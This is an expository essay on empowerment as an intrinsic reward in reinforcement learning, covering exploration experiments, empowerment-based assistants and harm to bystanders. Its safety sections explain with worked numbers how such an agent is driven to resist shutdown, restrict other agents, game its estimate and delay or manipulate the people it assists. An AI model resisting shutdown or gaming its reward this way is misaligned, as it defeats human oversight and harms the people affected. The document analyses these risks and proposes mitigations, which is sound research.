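A designer who can calculate empowerment can also use it as a reward. At each step the agent receives the empowerment of the state it is in, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathfrak{E}(s_t)\right].$$

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent can learn to visit states where empowerment is high, and to use more of the capacity it has there. Both are called empowerment maximisation, but neither raises the empowerment of a state. A state's empowerment is already a maximum over the ways the agent could act, so it depends only on the world, the sensors and the available actions.

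The empowerment reward needs no task and is available at every step. In a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, an agent that starts by moving at random gets zero for nearly everything it tries. Empowerment differs from cell to cell, so the agent can learn from its first moves. It also has a reason to avoid dead ends, because a state in which every action has the same result scores 0 bits.

Salge and colleagues also appeal to everyday preferences. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no wine to open, and they can decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without one. They would also rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, ill and in prison. Salge and colleagues call the common element preparedness and propose empowerment as a measure of it.

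### The argument from common options

A more ambitious argument holds that empowerment can stand in for almost any distant aim. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents with different distant aims need much the same things first, such as safety, knowledge, money and tools.
2. These things are useful because they widen the range of futures an agent can bring about.
3. Empowerment measures the width of that range.
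4. An agent that maximises its empowerment will therefore begin roughly as it would for almost any distant aim, and its designer doesn't need to know which one.

One person might want to found a school and another to sail round the world. Both could sensibly spend some years saving money and staying healthy.

The first premise depends on how patient the agent is. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the steps after the first ten carry 35% of the total weight, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ they carry 90%. An impatient agent has less reason to spend its first steps collecting options. Defenders can reply that near-term wants are the easiest to learn by other methods, so empowerment only has to cover the long-term ones.

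The third premise is weaker because empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, whether or not it is useful. An agent can therefore score higher by controlling many irrelevant switches than by having a set of useful options. Money and a very large collection of light switches both widen the range of possible futures, but only money is useful to both the founder and the sailor.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the beginning of a plan. At some point the founder has to buy a building and the sailor a boat, and empowerment doesn't determine when either of them should stop saving.

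### Evidence from agents exploring alone

An agent that maximises its empowerment may not explore. Salge and colleagues say that the measure was not designed to encourage exploration, since an agent with high empowerment can stay where it is, however little it knows about the rest of the world. But an agent must learn what its actions do before it can control what it senses, so empowerment might encourage exploration indirectly.

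*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested this conjecture in small grid worlds that gave a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. In MultiRoom, the agent had to pass through closed doors to reach the third of three rooms. In DoorKey, it had to find a key and unlock a door. In KeyCorridor, it had to fetch a key from behind one door, use it to open another, and pick up a ball.

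The experiment compared three agents that shared the same basic learning algorithm. The baseline agent learned only from the task reward. The "curious" agent got an additional reward for observations that a neural network found hard to compress, which is a sign of novelty. The third agent's additional reward resembled empowerment. One network predicted the next observation from the current one, and a second network predicted it from both the current observation and the action. The reward was the difference between their losses, which would be about zero if the action didn't affect the next observation.

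| Average frames until success | Baseline | Curious | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| DoorKey | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| KeyCorridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

Each figure is the mean of ten runs, and a run that never succeeded counts as ten million frames. In MultiRoom, the empowerment agent was about ten times as fast as the baseline, and the curious agent was faster still. In DoorKey, the empowerment reward made no measurable difference.

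In KeyCorridor, the empowerment agent was the fastest, but the evidence for its lead over the baseline is weak. Massari and colleagues report a p-value of 0.041 from a one-sided test, but they chose the direction of their tests after looking at the learning curves. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The reward also covered only one step and the agent's actual behaviour, so the experiment tested a quantity related to empowerment rather than empowerment itself.

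Empowerment looks more impressive in a larger environment. In the preprint *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers. Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment, trains two policies. The first runs skills from wherever the agent is, and how well a classifier can tell the skills apart gives an estimate of that starting point's empowerment. The second learns to reach starting points with high estimates.

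After a billion training steps without task reward, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt. The best previously reported figure for an agent exploring without a task was about 5.5, after the same amount of training. The agent gathered wood and saplings, made tools, and dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it built a kind of house out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

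Ji and colleagues influenced this result by defining empowerment over the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because control over health would include the ability to lower it. Many achievements in Crafter consist of collecting or making something, so a score based on the inventory favours them. The choice of variables also mattered in their robot simulations, where a four-legged robot went to the centre of its arena when empowerment covered its whole body and surroundings, and to a ball when empowerment covered only the ball's position.

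Evidence that people explore for the sake of control is weaker. In experiments by Yiu and colleagues, only the adults clearly preferred the machine that combined control with variety.

### A ticket the agent never uses

An agent that maximises empowerment ignores goals in states with few options, as Salge and colleagues concede. The same problem arises when the agent can reach a goal only by giving up options, as with the hiker on the peak.

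Suppose an agent is at a station with a single-use ticket to any one of seven towns. It can also stay where it is, so it has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits. Every town has one lamp that the agent can switch on or off and nothing else to do, which gives 1 bit. There is no way back. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at the station forever is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-0.9} = 30 \text{ bits},$$

while leaving at once is worth

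$$3 + 0.9\times\frac{1}{1-0.9} = 12 \text{ bits}.$$

The agent will therefore keep the ticket and never travel. A more patient agent has a stronger incentive to do this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two values are 300 and 102 bits. The ticket adds to the agent's score only while it is unused, although nobody would want a ticket they could never use.

Ji and colleagues partly address this with their two policies. During training, the empowerment-maximising policy acts first, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over. They describe this as accruing empowerment and then spending it. In the ball simulation, for example, the robot walks up to the ball under the first policy and kicks it in some direction under the second. The traveller would therefore use the ticket, but at a time set by the training algorithm, and a random skill would take them to a random town. Something other than empowerment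 still has to determine when to leave and where to go.

### When the estimate is wrong

Outside small worlds, the agent's reward is an estimate of empowerment, so training steers the agent towards states whose empowerment is overestimated. Suppose a hundred states all have a true empowerment of 2 bits, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest estimate will be about 3.25 bits on average. An agent that goes to that state has no more empowerment there than in any of the others, and it would pass over a state whose empowerment was 3 bits and correctly estimated.

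Ji and colleagues saw failures of this kind. When they defined empowerment over all 42 measurements of the four-legged robot and its surroundings, one version of their classifier learned to identify skills from tiny differences in movement, so the estimated information was high even though the robot did nothing meaningful. An older method sometimes had the robot kick the ball into a corner, where its empowerment should be low.

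Their estimate uses a neural network's prediction of how well the classifier will do over the rest of a skill. The estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if that prediction is accurate, so an inaccurate prediction can lead to overestimation.

The researchers therefore also measured behaviour directly, for instance by recording the robot's distance from the ball or counting achievements in Crafter. These checks are sensible, but they require someone to know what good behaviour looks like, which weakens the claim that the method needs no task.

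Simplified estimates can also miss influence that an agent has. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a machine that shows 1 if two successive actions differ and 0 if they are the same. Its display doesn't change after the first action. If the agent picks each action by a coin toss, the two actions together carry 1 bit of information about the final result, but neither carries any alone. A designer who added up one-step scores to save computation would give the agent no reward for learning to use this machine.

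### Higher scores without useful influence

Even an exact calculation can reward useless behaviour. If the agent on the open grid could install a recorder of its own past actions, it would nearly double its score at the centre without being able to reach any new cells.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, by Anatoly Belikov of the SingularityNET Foundation, collects several cases of this kind. In one, a robot with a notebook can fill it with random symbols. Each symbol records one of the robot's choices, so an alphabet of 32 symbols gives 5 bits per entry. Replacing the sensors with the complete state of the world doesn't help here, because the notebook is part of the world.

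Two agents can also give each other empowerment by exchanging messages. One sends a random message, and the other sends back a predictable reply that is different for each message. With 1,024 possible messages, the sender has 10 bits of control over what it receives. The two can take turns doing this indefinitely without accomplishing anything.

An agent can also raise its empowerment by widening the range of its actions. If it can push harder while the noise stays the same, each doubling of the range adds about 1 bit, whether or not the stronger pushes are useful.

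The simplest reply is to fix the range of actions and choose the sensors carefully, as Ji and colleagues did with the inventory, but the designer then has to decide in advance which effects matter. Belikov suggests changing the environment instead. He compares an agent that keeps flipping a many-setting switch to a person addicted to a computer game, who still has to stop when they run out of resources. A simulated agent could have an energy supply that falls with every action. When energy runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable, which lowers its empowerment, so it has to leave the switch and find food.

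Belikov presents this as a proposed experiment, not a result. The energy supply would stop the agent from flipping the switch continuously, but the agent could go straight back to flipping it after each meal.

### What discovered skills are good for

Skill discovery avoids some of these problems by treating empowerment as a way to prepare for later tasks. The skills are useful if the agent can quickly turn them into a good policy once it has a task.

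Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when this works. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The possible shares form a shape with flat sides, and for any reward that depends only on the state, a corner of this shape gives the best policy. Every skill that information maximisation discovers is best for some reward, but the number of distinct skills has an upper limit.

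A small example shows why the limit matters. Suppose an agent lives in three rooms, A, B and C, and has six basic routines. Each routine spends two-thirds of the time in one room and one-third in another. An observer who looks in at a random moment and sees which room the agent is in learns at most

$$\log_2 3 - h(1/3) \approx 0.667 \text{ bits}$$

about the routine. Three of the routines are enough to reach this maximum: mostly A and some B, mostly B and some C, and mostly C and some A. Learning the other three would add no information, so the agent has no incentive to learn them.

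Routines that the agent has not learned as skills can still be the best ones for a task. If time in A gives a reward of 2, time in B gives 3 and time in C gives 0, the best routine is mostly B and some A, with an average reward of 2.67. The best of the three learned skills, mostly A and some B, averages 2.33, so an agent that could only choose among its skills could not get the highest reward on this task.

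The same paper proves that information maximisation does, however, minimise regret against an unknown reward function, provided that the agent adapts to the task by a particular procedure. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward. The example makes this result plausible. On average, the three learned skills spend equal time in each room. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between this average and each of the six routines, including the three that the agent never learned, is 0.667 bits. Any other starting point would be further from at least one of them. The skills therefore give the agent a good starting point for learning, even though they may not include every routine it needs.

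The theorem also assumes that training finds the information-maximising skills, and in practice the skills may differ only in trivial ways. Garg and colleagues' robot paths a millimetre apart illustrated the danger. According to Ji and colleagues, a 2024 method called METRA (Metric-aware Abstraction) showed that the form of the classifier matters for getting sustained movement that covers a lot of space. Their own classifier has this form too. It gives each skill $z$, a direction in a learned space, the score

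$$f(s_0,s_+,z) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,z\cdot\big(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s_0)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder, $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_+$ is a later state and $\tau$ is a constant (0.1 in their experiments). A skill scores well if the agent has moved in that skill's direction in the learned space. When Ji and colleagues replaced this formula with a more flexible network, training became much less stable and the behaviour got worse, because the network could fit small details of the recorded data.

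They also found that skills learned from a single starting point were not enough. When they trained the skills separately from the policy that maximises empowerment, the skills themselves were meaningful, but the robot didn't reliably go to the centre of the arena, and the gripper didn't reliably go to its blocks. To estimate empowerment across a whole environment, an agent has to practise its skills in many places.

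### The safety argument

So far, the objections have been about wasted effort. An agent that succeeds in maximising its empowerment could also be dangerous, for the following reasons:

1. An agent has 0 bits of empowerment once someone has switched it off for good, and usually has more while it is running.
2. Other agents' unpredictable choices lower its empowerment when they affect the same outcomes.
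3. The agent can influence whether anyone switches it off and how much the others can do.
4. It can therefore get a higher score by preventing shutdown and by restricting other agents.

Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and describe aversion to death as a natural consequence of the theory. They had living creatures in mind, which benefit from this aversion. The agent in Crafter that killed zombies was acting on the same incentive.

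To see how strong the incentive can be, take an agent that has 3 bits at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it can run forever, its total is 30 bits. If a person has a 10% chance of switching it off at each step, the total is

$$\frac{3}{1-0.9\times 0.9} \approx 15.8 \text{ bits}.$$

Disabling the switch increases the sum of the agent's future rewards by about 14.2 bits, so the agent would accept several steps with no empowerment to do it. It would do this even if it feared nothing and had no desire to live.

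One reply is that the agent may have no way to affect the switch. If every training run ends after a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does, shutdown gives no policy an advantage over another. A short horizon also helps if the agent only compares the empowerment of neighbouring states, as in the early maze experiments, because the agent won't react to a switch beyond that horizon. A short horizon doesn't help if the agent maximises the discounted sum, since shutdown still removes all its later rewards. An agent that acts among people for long enough is also likely to find some way to affect what they do.

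### Other agents as noise

The second premise follows from the definition of capacity. Suppose an agent's button decides whether a lamp is on or off, which gives 1 bit. Another agent then passes the lamp and reverses the outcome 11% of the time. The first agent's empowerment falls to

$$1 - h(0.11) \approx 0.50 \text{ bits}.$$

Locking the other agent out of the room restores the first agent's full 1 bit of empowerment. The other agent had reduced it by being unpredictable. If it had reversed every outcome, the first agent could have pressed the button for the opposite result and still had 1 bit.

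Shah and colleagues build this idea into their calculations for groups. Each agent treats the effects of the others' actions as noise in its own channel. In the simplest case, with a gain of $g$, power $P$ and ordinary noise of variance 1, an agent's empowerment is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{g^2P}{1+k^2Q}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the other agent's power and $k$ is the strength of its effect on the first agent's outcome. If $g^2P = 3$, the agent has 1 bit on its own. Interference of $k^2Q = 2$ cuts this to half a bit.

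How the other agent divides its power also depends on the interference it receives. Shah and colleagues therefore apply water-filling to each agent in turn and repeat this until no agent can gain by changing its own allocation, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

The first experiment linked the tips of two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and its empowerment measured only its influence over that pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, the stronger agent usually swung its pendulum up and held it upright, while the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum back. With motors of similar strength, both pendulums could reach the top together. But each agent generally had less empowerment in this position than a dominant agent had when the motors were unequal, so a strong agent had no empowerment to gain by letting the other pendulum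 reach the top too.

The researchers also had one agent maximise the other's empowerment. The assisted agent could then get its pendulum upright in many cases where its own motor was too weak to do so alone. When the helper had more power, the assisted agent could succeed with an even weaker motor.

The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents moving at a constant speed. Each agent tended to line up with its neighbours but could also control its own turning. When the agents only lined up, the flock soon moved in one direction and their average empowerment fell steadily, because each agent's heading depended more and more on the others. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, though it had not been programmed to do so. In a version with 100 agents, 99 followers maximised the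 empowerment of one leader. The followers lined up with one another, and the leader travelled in the opposite direction.

These results support the argument about noise, with two reservations. First, each agent chose its actions on the assumption that the others would do nothing, so none of them planned to disable another. The stronger pendulum's dominance therefore came from the physics of the tendon as well as the objective. Second, the flock shows that agents can protect their empowerment without any one of them taking control.

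Other agents can be useful as well as disruptive. Salge and colleagues describe simulations by Philippe Capdepuy in which agents could sense only the density of other agents around them. An isolated agent had nothing to sense, and one in a dense crowd couldn't move, so the agents formed structures that avoided both extremes. In other situations, such as zero-sum games, one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's.

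An agent that knows what the others will do doesn't need to restrict them either. If the first agent could predict whether the passer-by was going to reverse the lamp, it would have the full bit even with the door open. Cooperation and better prediction can therefore serve the same purpose as a lock. But the objective doesn't favour them, and a stronger agent may find it easier to use the lock. It could also make the others more predictable by leaving them fewer choices.

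### Power as a means and power as the objective

Turner and colleagues' theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power is about agents with goals other than maximising empowerment. They consider a choice between two branches, one of which contains a copy of everything the other offers, plus more. As in their result about the push button and the switch, they reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many reassignments make the larger branch more likely to be optimal as favour the smaller one.

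For example, a very patient agent might have to choose between letting someone switch it off and going through a door to one of three rooms, where it will stay forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by going through the door. If the rewards were assigned at random, an agent that acts optimally would avoid shutdown three times out of four.

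The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can see completely, and an agent that finds the best policy. It also requires the larger branch to contain an exact counterpart of the smaller one, and a real building or computer network may not have such symmetries. The most contestable step is counting all 24 assignments equally. Designers choose rewards for particular purposes, and if they give the highest reward for being off after a task, an agent following the optimal policy will accept being switched off. Training may also produce an agent that doesn't follow the optimal policy for its reward. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect power-seeking over a wide range of goals, but not the probability that a particular trained system will seek power.

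The theorem isn't needed to explain why an agent that maximises empowerment seeks power, because power is its objective and not a means to something else. If the rooms behind the door offer any lasting choice, the agent goes through, and there is no equivalent of the 6 assignments in which being off is best. It also always has a use for power, whereas an agent that wants to reach a particular town will try to get a ticket and use it, and may have no further use for power once it has arrived. Other people matter to the travelling agent only if they stand in its way, but an agent that maximises empowerment scores lower whenever anyone unpredictable affects the same outcomes.

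A designer can limit what an empowerment objective covers. An agent whose only sensor reports its position on the open grid has a fixed maximum score, and it gains nothing from money or influence that doesn't affect its position. A goal such as making as many paperclips as possible has no such maximum. The limit on the empowerment objective holds only while the sensors and horizon stay fixed, and even then the agent would avoid being switched off.

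### Limiting the objective

One way to make empowerment safer and more useful is to add it to a task reward with a small weight $\beta$, as Massari and colleagues did with their intrinsic rewards. Suppose one of the seven towns gives a reward of 1 on arrival. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted reward is 0.9 for an agent at the station, but leaving reduces its empowerment by 2 bits at every later step, a discounted total of 18 bits. The agent will travel if $0.9 > 18\beta$, so $\beta$ must be below 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it must be below 0.005. A weight that is harmless at one discount factor can therefore stop an agent with a higher $\gamma$ from ever doing its task.

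Making the weight $\beta$ small doesn't remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. After the agent has arrived and collected its reward, it can gain only the 1 bit per step from the lamp, so staying on is still better than being off.

Another option is to use empowerment only in pre-training and then train the agent on the task reward alone. The traveller would then have no reason to keep its ticket, and the agent could no longer raise its empowerment score by writing in a notebook or resisting shutdown. Habits from pre-training may still last until further training changes them. For example, an agent that has learned to fight off zombies might also resist a person who tries to stop it. The new task may also give the agent reasons to seek power, and Turner and colleagues' theorem could apply to these.

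A third possibility is to cap the empowerment reward, so that the agent gets no credit above a certain level. With a cap of 1 bit, the station and the towns score the same, and any positive task reward is enough to make the agent travel. A cap of half a bit would remove the reason to lock out the agent that reverses the lamp 11% of the time. Estimates far above the cap would earn no extra credit, though a useless state could still attract the agent if its estimate wrongly reached the cap. Shutdown remains a problem because an agent that is off has 0 bits, which is below any cap.

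A designer could address shutdown directly by rewarding the agent for each step it spends switched off. If the agent would otherwise have 3 bits of empowerment per step, a reward of 3 would make it indifferent to shutdown. At 2.5 it would still resist, and at 3.5 it would try to get itself switched off. Setting the right reward requires an accurate estimate of the empowerment the agent gives up, and current estimates can be wrong by more than 0.5 bits.

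## Training an assistant to maximise a person's empowerment

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has reasons to prevent shutdown and to limit what people can do. A designer might avoid this by making the agent an assistant that is rewarded for a person's empowerment instead. The assistant then gets no reward for options that only it can use.

Suppose a person is locked in a room of nine cells, and a robot outside has the key. Over a long enough horizon, the person's empowerment is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. If the robot unlocks the door to a second room of nine cells, the person can reach 19 cells, counting the doorway, and their empowerment rises to $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ bits. If the robot then stands in the doorway, it falls back to 3.17 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore open the door and step aside, without knowing whether the person wants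 to go anywhere.

The usual alternative is to infer what people want from what they do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that this is difficult because people may act against their goals, change them or not know them, and because an assistant that pursues a slightly wrong reward can do serious harm. They compare an empowering assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make choices that matter instead of picking the best outcome for the child.

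Some supporters use the argument from common options to make a larger claim. If most long-term aims require much the same things first, an advanced AI could benefit people by empowering them, without a detailed account of human values. Its design would differ from that of a selfish AI mainly in whose options it counted. Supporters concede that both might begin by gathering knowledge and resources for themselves, which would make them hard to tell apart by their early behaviour. The similarity also makes mistakes more dangerous, because an AI that misidentified whose options to count could end up serving itself.

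### Assistants before 2025

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics, Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that a robot must protect people, obey them and preserve itself. Each rule has a counterpart in terms of channels, which a robot can follow without understanding a rule written in words. The robot can protect a person by keeping the person's empowerment high, obey by letting the person's actions influence its own, and preserve itself by keeping its own empowerment above zero.

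Yuqing Du and colleagues followed in 2020 with AvE (Assistance via Empowerment). Because channel capacity is hard to compute, they instead simulated the person moving at random many times and measured the variance of the person's final positions. An assistant that clears obstacles lets these random walks spread out further, which raises its score.

Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Suppose one person can reach only the two ends of a corridor, at positions 0 and 10, while a person in another corridor can reach all eleven positions from 0 to 10. If each reachable position is equally likely, the first person has a variance of 25 and an empowerment of 1 bit, and the second has a variance of 10 and an empowerment of 3.46 bits. Variance is also high for someone blown about at random by the wind, although that person has no control over where they end up.

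In 2022, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained assistants to preserve another agent's choice, which they measured by the states that agent could reach. This measure is simpler than empowerment because it depends only on the other agent's states and not on its actions, as Yang, Cakmak and colleagues point out in the 2025 preprint *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In a grid world, the assistant learned to open a door for the agent it was helping. In a game of tag, assistants trained this way protected an agent from its pursuers better than assistants trained with direct supervision did.

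Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would also work with images. Their objective adds up the person's effective empowerment, the influence the person actually exercises, over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_h,\pi_r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^h_t;\,s_+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $a^h_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $s_+$ is the state at a random later moment. The assistant learns two contrastive scores, much like those in EELMA, the later estimator for language-model agents, and its reward is the difference between them. For example, if knowing the person's action makes the later state four times as likely, the reward is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

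They also tried to show that more empowerment means more success. Suppose the person's reward function is drawn at random, with every state treated alike, and the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, to a degree $\beta$. If every state is reachable and the horizon is long enough, their theorem gives

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward over all the reward functions and $e \approx 2.718$. High effective empowerment then guarantees a certain average reward. But this is an average over everything a person might want, so the assistant could still do badly by the goals that real people have. In the example with the toggle board and the four rooms, nearly all the states that a random reward could favour were patterns of toggles.

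The first experiment used Du and colleagues' test, in which a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant moves blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method ended up about as good as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The second experiment used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A network trained to imitate human players replaced the person. The table gives the average reward Myers and colleagues report in three kitchens.

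| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most informative baseline. AvE never beat it, and reward inference fell far below it in Cramped Room, so a large lead over either of them proves little. Effective empowerment earned 21 to 40% more reward than the random assistant, which is a modest improvement for a trained assistant. The simulated cook may also behave differently from a person.

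In one Coordination Ring episode, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. This gave the cook's choice of pot more effect on what happened next, which is what the assistant was optimising. Finishing the nearly full pot might have produced a meal sooner.

### Giving up options on purpose

People often choose to have fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. The researchers don't want assistants to obstruct such decisions, but rewarding assistants for empowerment may encourage them to do so. The same problem arises when someone gives a friend the only key to the drinks cabinet, or when a leader wants others to share power, perhaps for fear of misusing it.

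One reply is that an assistant can't protect an option by refusing to let the person use it. The traveller with a ticket to any of seven towns has 3 bits of empowerment at the station, but this falls to 0 if the assistant would stop them from boarding any train, because the ticket then has no effect. The assistant therefore has to leave the choice to the traveller, unlike an agent that keeps its own ticket unused to preserve its options.

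The reply does not cover delay or persuasion. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the traveller's discounted empowerment is 12 bits if they leave at once and $3 + 0.9 \times 12 = 13.8$ bits if they leave one step later. An assistant can therefore gain 1.8 bits by finding a reason to postpone the trip, without taking the ticket away. It could also persuade the traveller to stay by praising the station.

A longer horizon helps in some cases, since a child or a marriage also opens up possibilities that a short horizon would miss. But some sacrifices close off more possibilities than they open, even in the long run, and people are entitled to make those too. With a measure based on goals, a designer could list "the cabinet stays locked all month" as a goal, and handing over the key would make that goal easier to attain, but someone would have to think of listing it.

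A sleeping person's actions have no influence on the next few steps, so an assistant with a short horizon would gain by waking them. With a longer horizon, it has a reason to let them sleep only if tiredness reduces what they can do tomorrow. If tiredness causes mistakes without reducing what they can do, it lowers their individual power but not their empowerment in its original form.

### Options people cannot understand

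Suppose an assistant seats a person in front of 1,024 unmarked buttons, each of which rearranges the city differently according to a secret code. The person's empowerment, calculated from the true probabilities, is 10 bits, far more than a labelled light switch would give them. Yet they can't use any of it to make the city better. The swapped interface raised a similar problem, but there the person could learn the new arrangement by trying both controls.

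A designer could calculate empowerment from what the person knows instead of what the assistant knows. All 1,024 buttons look alike to someone who doesn't have the code, so they count as one action and the person has 0 bits of empowerment, as with the hundred buttons of which only one worked. The assistant could then increase the person's empowerment by labelling the buttons. This requires a good model of what the person understands, which may be as hard to learn as what the person wants.

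Another solution is to count goals. Someone who wants a particular arrangement of the city has one chance in 1,024 of pressing the right button. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in the preprint *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a version of individual power that can be negative. With their exponent of 2, the buttons score

$$\log_2\left(1{,}024 \times \frac{1}{1{,}024^2}\right) = -10 \text{ bits},$$

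compared with 1 bit for two labelled buttons that always work. The more outcomes the unmarked buttons have, the lower this score becomes.

The same reasoning limits the length of a menu. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of items is about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1},$$

where $e^{\beta_h}$ is how many times as likely the person is to pick the item they want as any particular other item, and $\zeta$ is the exponent. In the earlier menu example this ratio was 21, so with $\zeta = 2$ the formula gives exactly 20 items. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would keep adding items.

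### Steering the person

An assistant can also raise its score by influencing where people go. In another of Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, the agent receiving help wanted to reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. An assistant that planned far enough ahead moved out of the agent's way. An assistant with a shorter planning horizon blocked the entrance, because an agent has few choices inside a tunnel, and this kept the agent from the reward.

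Training an assistant to maximise effective empowerment also gives it an incentive to change how the person behaves, because the measure depends on their behaviour. Someone who always turns left at a junction contributes 0 bits there, since their action is certain in advance. If the assistant made them hesitate and turn right half the time, the score could rise to 1 bit, although the junction and the person's abilities would be the same. The original definition avoids this problem by taking a maximum over everything the person could do.

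Myers and colleagues warn of a third way an assistant could get a high score. Their method assumes that the person and the assistant see the same states. An assistant that can restrict its own observations may be able to raise its estimate of the person's empowerment without improving the person's position. They also note that someone could reverse the sign of the reward and train an assistant to reduce the influence of political opponents. The method doesn't determine whose empowerment matters, so a designer has to decide.

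### What happens to bystanders

Most of this research considered an assistant and one person. Yang and colleagues added a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant has no instruction to help. They compare a trained assistant, with policy $\pi_A$, to a reference assistant in the same place. Let $J_B$ be the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode. The disempowerment that the trained assistant causes is

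$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

If the bystander accumulates 20 bits with the reference assistant present and 15 with the trained one, $D_B$ is 5 bits. Any positive value counts as disempowerment. A measure of which places remain reachable could miss some of these losses, because a bystander may still be able to reach all the same places but have less control over when it gets there.

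Such losses arise from actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the reference assistant does, by a discounted total of five times, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If everything else the assistant does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 0.4 bits, the bystander loses at least $5 \times 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.6$ bits. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The theorem does not show how often its condition holds, so they built a set of test environments called Disempower-Grid.

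Each environment is a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander take the shortest route to their goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's three-step empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They varied what the assistants could do and generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities. The reference assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

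| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range for assistants that maximise empowerment is therefore 27 to 56%. The preprint's headline range of 27 to 96% also includes assistants that infer goals. The two objectives did not differ significantly when assistants could only move nearby boxes. They differed significantly when assistants could move any box, and the difference was largest when assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps.

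Yang and colleagues suggest that the largest gap arises because an assistant focused on the user's goal gains by freezing anyone who might get in the way. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment has less to gain from freezing a bystander, because its estimate of that empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. The result is encouraging for empowerment, but it may depend on that assumption, since removing someone else's interference can also raise an agent's capacity, as in the example of the lamp and the unpredictable passer-by.

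The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and waited inside it. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there.

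In that last case, leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment because the reference is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident. If the reference were an assistant that does nothing, leaving the box there would cause no loss. Whether one calls this harm or a failure to help depends on which comparison one thinks is fair.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because they count losses of any size. If an assistant's effects on bystanders were random, about half of the layouts would show a loss. Rates of 27 to 56% are therefore good evidence that an assistant can help one person while harming another, but not that it usually does. The appendix describes a limited estimate of empowerment. A person chooses only the first of three moves, everyone moves at random after that, and only the person's final position counts. Because the assistant also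 moves at random, the estimate reflects how it has arranged the boxes but not how it would respond to the bystander.

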